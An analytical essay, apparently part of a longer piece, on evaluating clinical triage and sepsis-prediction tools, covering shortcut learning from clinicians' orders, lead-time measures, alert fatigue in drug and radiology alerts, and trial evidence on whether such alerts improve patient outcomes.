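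Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that the standard checks miss this problem. Ordinary data leakage occurs when a test uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code, and researchers can find it by checking timestamps. An antibiotic order passes that check because it was already in the record at that time. External validation doesn't help much either if doctors at the second hospital order the same tests when they are worried.

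The effect may be large across hospital prediction. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that use the full record. Staff actions evidently carry a lot of information about how ill a patient is. A tool that draws on them will be weakest before anyone notices that the patient is ill, which is when an alert would help most.

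The paper recommends deciding in advance when staff will use the tool, choosing an observable sign that clinicians have recognised the problem, and testing only the predictions made before that sign. It also recommends repeating the test with other signs, because each one is imperfect. A doctor may worry for hours before ordering anything, and some wards order lactate tests routinely. The paper warns that excluding later predictions changes which patients remain in the analysis, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the model's performance depended on clinicians having already recognised the problem. The paper offers arguments and a method, but no new results from patients.

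Version 2 does much better than version 1 when the test excludes scores that came after clinicians' orders. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC range across the four systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. When Dutta and colleagues removed scores that came after culture or antibiotic orders, they found no loss in performance under the definition of sepsis used to train the model.

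Lactate was the exception in their study. Using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but the average precision, a summary of PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That probably means a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis, so the two AUROCs are not strictly comparable.

Before clinicians acted, version 1 had no useful accuracy, while version 2 kept nearly all of its accuracy. A buyer would not have expected this difference from Epic's own AUROCs, which make version 2 look like a modest upgrade.

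### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. At Tufts, the median lead time was two hours for the 650 sepsis cases the model flagged, and a quarter of those cases had 45 minutes or less. The median excludes the 399 cases the model did not flag in time, so a tool that flagged very few cases could still have a long median lead time.

Lead time also depends on which event ends the interval. Wong and colleagues measured it for version 2 both to when patients met the criteria for sepsis and to the first sign that clinicians had recognised the condition.

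| Median lead time (hours) | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met the criteria | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Before clinicians' first order | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

OHSU had the longest lead time by the first measure, but its lead time by the second was less than half of Michigan's. At Emory, a typical correct alert came less than an hour and a half before a clinician acted anyway. That may still help a patient with sepsis, but a nurse has to open the chart, find a physician and persuade them within that time.

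The choice of sepsis definition also affects how useful a model appears. Using the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues found a median lead time of 4.5 hours under SEP-1, 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event.

All of these definitions may date sepsis later than a clinician would. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). If the same were true at Tufts, a typical alert would arrive about five hours after these clinicians would have begun treatment. This comparison is rough because the cases came from different patients, and because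 someone reading about a single patient for a study probably spots trouble sooner than a doctor caring for 15. Even a gap half as large would exceed the two-hour lead at Tufts.

Very long lead times are also suspect. At OHSU, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. Do and colleagues argue that models that seem to predict sepsis days or weeks ahead are probably detecting poor general health, and that an alarm more than half a day early may not prompt any specific action. If a frail patient scores 40 on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert is credited with 72 hours of lead time, though nobody could have treated the sepsis on Monday.

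### Excluded patients and proxy outcomes

Researchers have to leave some patients out, and their choices can shift the results in either direction. The Tufts study excluded 119 hospitalisations because the first score came only when sepsis began. This is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, since it made none before sepsis began in those cases. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis cases the tool will catch should count them as missed, which lowers the sensitivity from 62% to about 56%. The adjustment would be larger at a site like Michigan, where the rule about early blood counts removed 30% of cases.

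Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three kinds of model on an American intensive care database. They dated sepsis onset in three ways accepted under Sepsis-3: when organ dysfunction occurred, when doctors suspected infection, or whichever came first. The choice of date changed the AUROC by up to six percentage points, slightly more than the choice of model did.

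Most of that effect came from excluding patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, because the "whichever came first" rule put more patients in that group. One neural network had an AUROC of 0.856 when onset was the time of suspicion and 0.793 under "whichever came first". Excluding the same early cases from both analyses lowered the first figure to 0.805 and almost closed the gap.

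Including many low-risk patients has the opposite effect. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis. These patients were easy to rank, which helped to produce the overall AUROC of 0.89. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alerts for this group, the model would have flagged 35.7% of them. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Staff who relied on the overall figure in a ward for older patients would expect the tool to perform noticeably better than it would.

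Billing codes cause a different problem because they miss patients whose sepsis nobody recorded. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, the hospital records it in the billing codes of 60, and a tool flags 45 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. The tool's sensitivity is 75% when measured against billing codes, but 55% when measured against all the patients with sepsis. The test also counts the 10 flagged patients without a sepsis code as false alarms, although they may include people whose doctors missed the illness and so could be the tool's most valuable alerts.

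The invented numbers assume that the tool does better on the coded patients, which is likely if it was trained on billing codes or clinicians' orders. Published results for version 1 are at least consistent with this. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, well above the Michigan result, although the hospitals also differed. A hospital can check whether this is true of its own patients fairly cheaply by having clinicians review a random sample of charts, including patients without a sepsis code, and comparing the tool's alerts with the clinicians' judgment.

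## Why clinicians stop responding to alerts

A correct and early alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. The longest record of how clinicians treat computer alerts comes from prescribing software, which has warned doctors about allergies, overdoses and risky drug combinations since the 1990s. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, often for good reasons, so it is hard to tell how many dismissals come from fatigue.

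### What counts as alert fatigue

Van der Sijs, a hospital pharmacist in Rotterdam, began to study the problem after doctors admitted that they often dismissed drug warnings without reading them. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) defines alert fatigue as a state in which alerts take up so much of a clinician's time and attention that the clinician overrides, or proceeds despite, relevant alerts without good reason, along with irrelevant ones. Hospital records show overrides but not the clinician's state of mind, so researchers mostly look for clinicians responding less often as alerts become more numerous or less informative.

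An override is justified if the clinician has considered the alert and has a good reason to go ahead, for example because the patient has taken both drugs together for years. This is hard to judge when a clinician dismisses an alert out of habit and happens to be right. The Rotterdam software warned doctors about combining two kinds of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and diuretics. The warning matters when a patient who already takes a diuretic starts an ACE inhibitor, but it is irrelevant in the reverse order, which is more common. Doctors saw the same warning either way and learned to dismiss it. When van der Sijs gave them the dangerous order in a simulation, most of them handled it wrongly. By this definition, dismissing the harmless version without thinking is also unjustified, even though the patient is fine.

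Alarm fatigue is the equivalent problem with bedside monitors, which sound when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit. The two problems overlap with wearable sensors, which can feed a risk score that sends a message to a nurse's phone. A better alert threshold won't help much if a loose sensor causes most of the false messages, and a better sensor won't help much if the score is poor. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from such systems. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and staff in some hospitals deliberately switched the alarms off.

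Automation bias is the opposite mistake, in which a clinician accepts wrong output from software, including the absence of a flag. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a German breast-screening programme took a median of 16 seconds to read scans the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds to read scans without a tag. That could be automation bias, or the tagged scans could simply be easier. The researchers had no baseline because they could not measure reading times in the comparison group. They calculated that if no radiologist had read the tagged scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Shorter reading looks fairly sensible on that evidence, but a radiologist who skims a tagged scan and misses a visible cancer has still shown automation bias.

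Some clinicians ignore alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

### What the drug-alert studies found

In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and three colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. At one Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

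Later studies found similar override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The rate was lower in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug interaction warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reported that doctors there accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts that remained.

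Reviewers who checked patients' charts often agreed with doctors' decisions to override alerts, which makes these rates less alarming. In one study from the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Overrides of allergy warnings were at the higher end, while the share was often much lower for warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function.

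Doctors also override more selectively than the overall rates suggest. At one hospital in the 2006 review, they overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of milder ones. In a study of dosing alerts for kidney patients, they overrode 68% of all alerts. They could evidently tell correct alerts from incorrect ones to some extent, but they still overrode 48% of the correct ones.

A correct alert can also be useless. In two studies, reviewers judged 36.5% and 39% of alerts false, but doctors overrode 68% of alerts in one study and over 90% in the other. Doctors presumably already knew the information in many of the correct alerts. A triage alert can be useless in the same way if it flags a patient the team is already treating.

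### Too many alerts or too much repetition

Alert fatigue has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. If clinicians have too much information to sort through, a hospital should cut the uninformative alerts. If clinicians stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often, changing its appearance might be enough.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The data included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

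The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. On this estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no more likely to dismiss reminders than others.

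The study does not prove that extra reminders cause the drop, because it compared different clinicians without changing how many reminders any of them received. Contrary to the main result, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often. The researchers suspected a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they took, and a similar difference could have affected the main result. The researchers learned little from the acceptance rate for drug alerts, because it was below 1% and had almost no room to fall.

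Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped noticing new reminders, but they could follow only six. Responses to one of these, for flu vaccination, peaked early and later dropped, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders make a weak test, especially because the clinicians typically saw more than 4,000 a year and may have tired of reminders in general long before the new ones appeared. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, the response rate to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

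### From low PPV to missed emergencies

The usual argument for worrying about false alerts is that they make some patients with emergencies wait longer for treatment. Emergencies are rare, so most alerts are false. Staff who see many false alerts respond less to all of them, and so ignore some true ones.

Researchers have measured the low PPV of sepsis alerts directly, and Wong and colleagues put it at 2% to 4% for a four-hour horizon.

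The evidence for the drop in response is mainly correlational. Besides their own results, Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of warfarin alerts, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. Before-and-after studies can mislead because removing alerts can lower the override rate without any change in behaviour. When one hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The same fall would occur if pharmacists overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, leaving 430 overrides in 500 alerts.

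There is some direct evidence that clinicians also respond less to true alerts. The Rotterdam simulation showed this for the blood pressure drugs. In another of van der Sijs's studies, 48% of the doctors who answered a questionnaire had not noticed that the software had started showing how serious each interaction was at the top of the warning. Doctors in the simulation ignored warnings not only because of fatigue but also because they trusted that a colleague had already dealt with the problem.

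The evidence of harm from overrides is weaker. In three studies from the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the three assessed whether the events were preventable; one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. A study in intensive care, summarised by Harvard RMF, found that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no harm after 43 overrides of warnings against drug combinations that doctors should never use, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

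Applying these findings on drug alerts to emergencies is an assumption, because the studies counted harm from drugs and did not measure delays in treating sepsis or stroke. Also, a doctor who ignores a drug warning goes ahead with a possibly dangerous order, while a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert leaves the patient with the usual care. Still, trainee doctors seem to tire of sepsis alerts too. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, from January 2026, many described the alerts as disruptive and unhelpful.

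### When ignoring an alert makes sense

A nurse who ignores an alert with a PPV of 4% may be making good use of limited time. Staff must check 25 patients to find one true case, which takes about two hours if each check takes five minutes. If nurses would have found three in four of the true cases without the alert, each additional case takes more than eight hours to find. That leaves nurses less time for other patients, some of whom may be at greater risk.

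I think this objection is right about some tools, especially where alerts mostly name patients whom staff already worry about. But alerts with a low PPV can still be worth checking if finding one true case early is worth more than the 25 checks it takes, or 100 checks if staff already suspected three in four of the true cases. Five minutes is little time to spend on a patient with unrecognised sepsis, and a ward with enough staff might reasonably spend it.

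If all alerts look the same, a nurse should check every one if the checks are worth the time, and otherwise none. In practice, clinicians may do neither. Ancker and colleagues suggest that they may be "probability matching", which means responding about as often as a response proves useful. This is a poor policy when alerts look the same, because checking a random 4% of flagged patients would find only about 4% of the true cases among them.

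Nurses who know their patients well enough to choose which alerts to follow up can do much better than chance, but the override rate does not show whether they are doing so. If two wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are true, and each responds to 100, both have an override rate of 90%, even if one ward catches far more of the true alerts.

| | Override rate | True alerts followed up | False alerts followed up |
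|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 90% | 36 of 40 | 64 of 960 |
| Ward B | 90% | 4 of 40 | 96 of 960 |

Ward A is using the alerts well, while Ward B is doing no better than chance. A hospital can tell them apart only by checking which alerts were true. The reasons staff enter for overrides are a poor substitute. The Saudi hospitals recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and in a study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, recommends that managers track response times, override reasons and later safety problems as well as the override rate.

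### The cost of false flags in radiology

Radiologists cannot ignore a flag as easily as a nurse can close a pop-up, because they have to read the scan anyway and sign the report. An incorrect flag mainly wastes their time.

The best-known estimate comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' teleradiology service, whose radiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) used 61,704 head scans to evaluate software that flags suspected brain bleeds. Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. The software's specificity was 92.1%, but its positive predictive value (PPV) was 21.1%, meaning that 1,192 of its 5,656 flags were correct.

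Among scans without a bleed, those with a false flag took a median of 8 minutes 7 seconds to read, 1 minute 14 seconds longer than those without a flag. The difference in means, which is better for calculating the total, was 1 minute 2 seconds. Over 14 months, false flags added about 77 hours of reading time, or just under four minutes for each bleed the software correctly flagged.

Some of this time is probably not due to the software. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists the common causes of false flags, which include image artefacts, calcium deposits, strokes and earlier surgery. Scans with these features would take longer to read even without a flag. The team could check this by running the software on scans from before it was introduced and seeing whether the ones it flags also took longer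 to read.

Unflagged scans without a bleed also took an average of 13 seconds longer than bleed-free scans had before the software arrived. Across 52,281 scans, that adds up to about 189 hours, more than twice the time added by the false flags. The increase is hard to attribute to the software because staffing, the mix of patients or anything else that changed between the two periods could explain it. Still, a hospital that measured only flagged scans would miss it.

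At Emory University, by contrast, senior radiologists' median reading time for head scans fell slightly, from 194 seconds in the year before a triage tool arrived to 183 seconds in the year after (Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025, *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment*). The researchers did not analyse false flags separately, so these could have slowed radiologists there too while other scans went faster.

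Radiologists at the Veterans Affairs service were not enthusiastic. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 of them:

- 18.5% agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable.
- 33.8% agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits. Among specialists in brain imaging, 52.2% did.
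- 3.1% trusted the software when it conflicted with their own first impression.
- 6.2% looked less carefully at scans that the software had labelled negative.
- 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it.

The last answer may explain why radiologists spend time on flags they don't believe. Few respondents reported looking less carefully, which is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but people are poor judges of their own attention, and the survey did not measure behaviour. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond.

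### What each remedy gives up

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed cases. Suppose the Veterans Affairs software had a stricter setting with a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 65%. On the same scans, false flags would fall from 4,464 to about 2,270, saving about 38 hours of reading, but the number of scans with unflagged bleeds would rise from 384 to about 552. Radiologists would still read these roughly 168 additional scans, but without a prompt to read them sooner.

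Hospitals have found it hard to accept less sensitivity in exchange for fewer alerts, even when the alerts are widely disliked. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden warnings the hospital could safely switch off for everyone, and found few. Many feared errors that the warnings might have prevented. A change to the Dutch national drug database was meant to make warnings about heart-rhythm side effects more specific, but hospital pharmacists considered the loss of sensitivity unacceptable.

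**Muting** an alert stops it from repeating for a set time. Ancker and colleagues considered limiting repeats a promising way to reduce alert fatigue. It probably is for drug alerts, since a second warning about the same two drugs contains nothing new. But a second sepsis alert may mean that the patient has become worse, which is why muting reduced the sepsis model's AUROC to 0.53 at Tufts. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, though this would bring back some of the alerts that muting was meant to prevent.

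Routing alerts to a dedicated nurse, who checks them and calls the ward if necessary, spares everyone else the interruptions. The UC San Diego sepsis tool produced about 235 alerts a month, or eight a day, which one person could easily handle. But covering one post around the clock takes four or five full-time nurses, the dedicated nurse knows the patients less well than the ward staff do, and each call adds a delay. Routing also doesn't change the PPV, so the same false alerts all go to the dedicated nurse.

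Changing who handles an alert also shifts responsibility, which staff may resist. In Rotterdam, some warnings concerned only what time of day a patient should take two drugs, and nurses were already adjusting the times informally. Van der Sijs proposed making this an official nursing task, but the head nurses and medical coordinators refused.

Two other methods have smaller drawbacks. Software can use more of the patient's record to suppress clearly pointless alerts, as the San Diego tool does for patients already receiving sepsis treatment. This fails only when the record is wrong or out of date. Better timing also helps. A clinician in the 2026 interview study described opening a chart with a specific goal and having no interest in the unrelated alert that appeared. Many sepsis alerts appear when a clinician opens a chart, because the hospital can be sure that someone is looking then.

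Labelling alerts by importance sounds equally harmless, but the results were mixed in Rotterdam. Doctors found the labels useful and then overrode more alerts.

### Why an accuracy test cannot show any of this

Stand-alone tests involve no clinicians, so they can't show whether clinicians tire of alerts. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found 32 published studies of commercial software for brain bleeds, and only 21.9% of them were prospective. The studies' main results were sensitivity, specificity and accuracy in measuring the size of a bleed.

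Studies with human readers are a limited guide to how clinicians will respond to alerts after deployment, because they usually include many positive cases, as clearance tests do. Most flags in these studies are therefore correct, and readers have good reason to trust them. The same readers might behave differently after a month in which four in five flags were false.

How clinicians respond to a tool also depends on how many alerts they get from other software. The typical clinician studied by Ancker and colleagues received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. A new tool that adds two alerts a shift could be welcome on a ward with few alerts but go unread on one where staff already dismiss dozens. Its maker cannot test for this, because the total number of alerts differs between hospitals and changes whenever a hospital installs other software.

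Running the tool in silent mode at the hospital measures the number of alerts and the PPV for local patients, which are the best available warning of trouble. But staff do not see the alerts in silent mode, so their response remains unknown until the tool goes live.

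## Whether triage alerts speed care or improve outcomes

Premise 5 is that care improves when staff respond to a tool. American radiologists tested a version of this premise in breast screening for more than a decade, using software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist reads the images, then displays the marks and looks again. The software does not sort patients by urgency, but hospitals adopted it because they expected software that finds disease in stored images to help doctors find it in patients, and they now apply the same reasoning to triage tools.

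### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998, the FDA granted premarket approval to the first computer-aided detection system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. The early evidence looked strong. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000), the system marked 906 of 1,083 cancers that mammography had found (84%). A panel of radiologists also judged that 115 of the women's earlier mammograms already showed enough to call the woman back, and the software marked 89 of these (77%). Medicare began to pay extra for the software in 2001, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

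Two large studies then measured how computer-aided detection software performed in practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, during which seven adopted the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

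| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, specificity fell by more than chance would explain and biopsies rose by nearly 20%, while the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance. Lehman's study covered digital mammograms from years when the software was already routine. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was lower with it. This makes it less likely that Fenton's results were poor because the radiologists were new to the software and reading film.

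The early tests could not have predicted this because they counted marks, and a mark helps only if it changes the radiologist's decision. Of 1,000 women screened, about five have cancer, and a radiologist working alone finds four. If the software puts two false marks on each examination, the radiologist has to dismiss about 2,000 marks to find the one missed cancer, which the software may not have marked. The 77% figure would hold in practice only if radiologists picked out that one mark among the false ones.

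Newer breast-screening software has done much better in live screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. It increased cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut readings by 44%. The older software's failure is therefore not evidence that AI cannot help, but no stand-alone test could have shown which of the two products would help in live screening.

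### Sepsis alerts and deaths

The best-known success among triage alerts is TREWS, a sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues evaluated it in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022). TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. When a clinician opened and confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no one did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

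All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with late or absent ones, not patients with and without the software. Clinicians may respond sooner on quiet shifts, when care is better in other ways, or to patients whose sepsis is typical and easier to treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staffing and the clarity of the diagnosis are harder to measure. The result is good evidence that prompt response is associated with higher survival, but weaker evidence that the alert caused the difference.

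Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after nurses began to receive alerts from COMPOSER, the San Diego tool. They estimated that deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (17% in relative terms) after the alerts began. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5 percentage points. However, they compared about five months of alerts with nearly two years beforehand, and the earlier period included several waves of Covid-19.

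The strongest evidence comes from a much simpler alert, tested in the SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, late 2024). In the trial, 45 wards at Saudi hospitals switched on a sepsis alert in random order. The alert used breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of death within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, and doctors ordered more lactate tests and fluids. Because the order was random, better staffing or a milder winter is an unlikely explanation. The trial supports premise 5 for sepsis alerts in general, but it also suggests that much of the benefit may come from prompting staff to look at the patient. A hospital considering a more accurate model would therefore want to know how much it adds to a simple prompt.

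### Stroke, head scans and emergency triage

A randomised trial has also tested alerts for blocked brain arteries. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) switched on alerts at four Houston-area stroke centres in random order. The software messaged the stroke team's phones within minutes of the scan. Among 243 patients, thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot through a catheter, began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival with the alerts on (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Patients' later independence did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect the modest benefit that 11 minutes might bring.

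In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared visits to three emergency departments before and after the introduction of the acuity tool that Levin and colleagues later costed. They reported that nurses became better at identifying patients who would need critical care, and that patients moved through the departments faster. Two of the co-authors work for Danaher. The study also had no comparison departments without the tool over the same period, so a change in staffing or patient numbers could account for part of the gain. Evidence on such tools is generally thin. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies and lists no randomised trial among their designs.

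Several before-and-after studies report faster handling of head scans. Yesil (2026), in *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays*, summarises research on more than 20,000 emergency visits at the University of Washington. The time to a report fell from 214 to 201 minutes after software began to flag suspected brain bleeds. Yesil puts more weight on the time patients took to reach a hospital bed, which was a median of 423.5 minutes for those with a flagged scan and 523 for those without.

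The second comparison is very weak evidence of the software's effect, because most flagged patients have a bleed, most unflagged patients do not, and hospitals find beds sooner for patients with bleeds whether or not any software is running. The relevant comparison is between patients with bleeds before and after the software arrived, which shows a saving of 13 minutes, or 6%.

Some reported gains are too large for faster reading of scans to explain. Weissflog and colleagues describe a study in which the average hospital stay for patients with brain bleeds fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days after the hospital introduced Aidoc's software. Earlier reading saves minutes or hours, so it would have to prevent a good deal of brain damage to shorten stays by 1.3 days. If it did, researchers should also see earlier surgery or fewer deaths. A change in discharge practice would be a simpler explanation.

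### Studies that found no benefit

At Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden, software called HealthICH+ flagged suspected brain bleeds in the radiologists' worklist. Its FDA clearance rested partly on a stand-alone test with 199 positive and 228 negative scans. In *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024) studied 2,306 patients and found that the software was as accurate as promised, with a positive predictive value of 82%. But for acute scans that arrived outside office hours, the median time to a report was 27.5 minutes if the software had flagged them and 28.4 minutes if it had not. The differences between flagged and unflagged scans were not statistically significant in any category.

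The researchers then looked for individual patients who might have benefited. About half of the flagged scans (140) had a report sooner than the median unflagged scan of the same priority. That is the share one would expect if the flag did nothing, though the researchers describe these patients as having a time benefit. A neurosurgery resident reviewed 139 of their records. Seventeen patients moved to a higher level of care and eight had emergency surgery within 24 hours, but neither group had gained more time than the rest. The patients who gained at least half an hour also numbered 17. All of them had routine scans, ten of which were checks on a diagnosis doctors already knew about, and none needed a neurosurgeon.

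Bark and colleagues think the hospital was already prioritizing urgent scans without the software. Referring doctors marked urgent scans as acute, CT technicians told radiologists about anything suspicious, and the neurosurgeon on call often looked at acute scans without waiting for a report. A smaller hospital, where inexperienced doctors read scans first, might benefit more. The study is limited because it compared flagged scans with unflagged ones instead of comparing periods with and without the software, and because eight operations are too few to rule out a useful reduction in time to surgery.

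A larger study reached a similar result. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective evaluation of nearly 10,000 head scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in which radiologists were neither more accurate nor faster with a commercial triage system than without it.

The most informative negative result comes from *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), which studied two local hospitals in Catalonia that send stroke patients to a specialist centre in Barcelona for thrombectomy. A neurologist at the centre assesses each patient by video and decides whether to transfer them. The Methinks Stroke Suite was meant to speed this up by estimating from a plain CT whether a large artery was blocked, so that the neurologist could order the ambulance without waiting for an angiogram. Its maker reported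 a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 87.7% for this task.

The researchers compared 129 patients transferred before the neurologists received the software's results with 136 transferred afterwards.

| | Before | After | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to transfer request | 59 min | 61 min | −2.4 min (−6.2 to +4.5) |
| Time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | | | −31.3 min (−60.9 to −13.7) |
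| Patients with an angiogram at the local hospital | 28% | 81% | |
| Patients scanned again at the specialist centre | 79% | 42% | |

Treatment began half an hour earlier, although neurologists requested transfers no sooner. The researchers more plausibly attribute the earlier treatment to the local hospitals' increased capacity for angiograms than to the software. The local hospitals could do many more of these scans, so fewer patients needed another one at the specialist centre. The software was supposed to make these angiograms unnecessary. A hospital that tracked only the time to treatment would have credited the software. Disability after 90 days was the same in both groups.

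The neurologists did not order transfers based on the software's rating alone, and the results suggest this was sensible. Of the 61 thrombectomy patients with a result from the plain scan, the software had rated 20 as having a low probability of a blocked artery. Neurologists also cannot check the rating by looking at a plain scan, whereas an angiogram shows the blockage itself. Because the protocol left the decision to the neurologist, the study cannot show what would have happened if every high rating had triggered an ambulance transfer. Such a rule would have sped up some transfers and sent other patients on unnecessary journeys of 30 to 60 minutes.

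Reviews describe the stroke evidence inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) cites a cluster-randomised trial in which detection software reduced treatment delays. Olive-Gadea and colleagues list the Houston trial among the larger studies that failed to replicate early gains. The Houston trial's result on time to treatment fits Dinc and Ardic's description better.

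### A study that reported 61% lower odds of death

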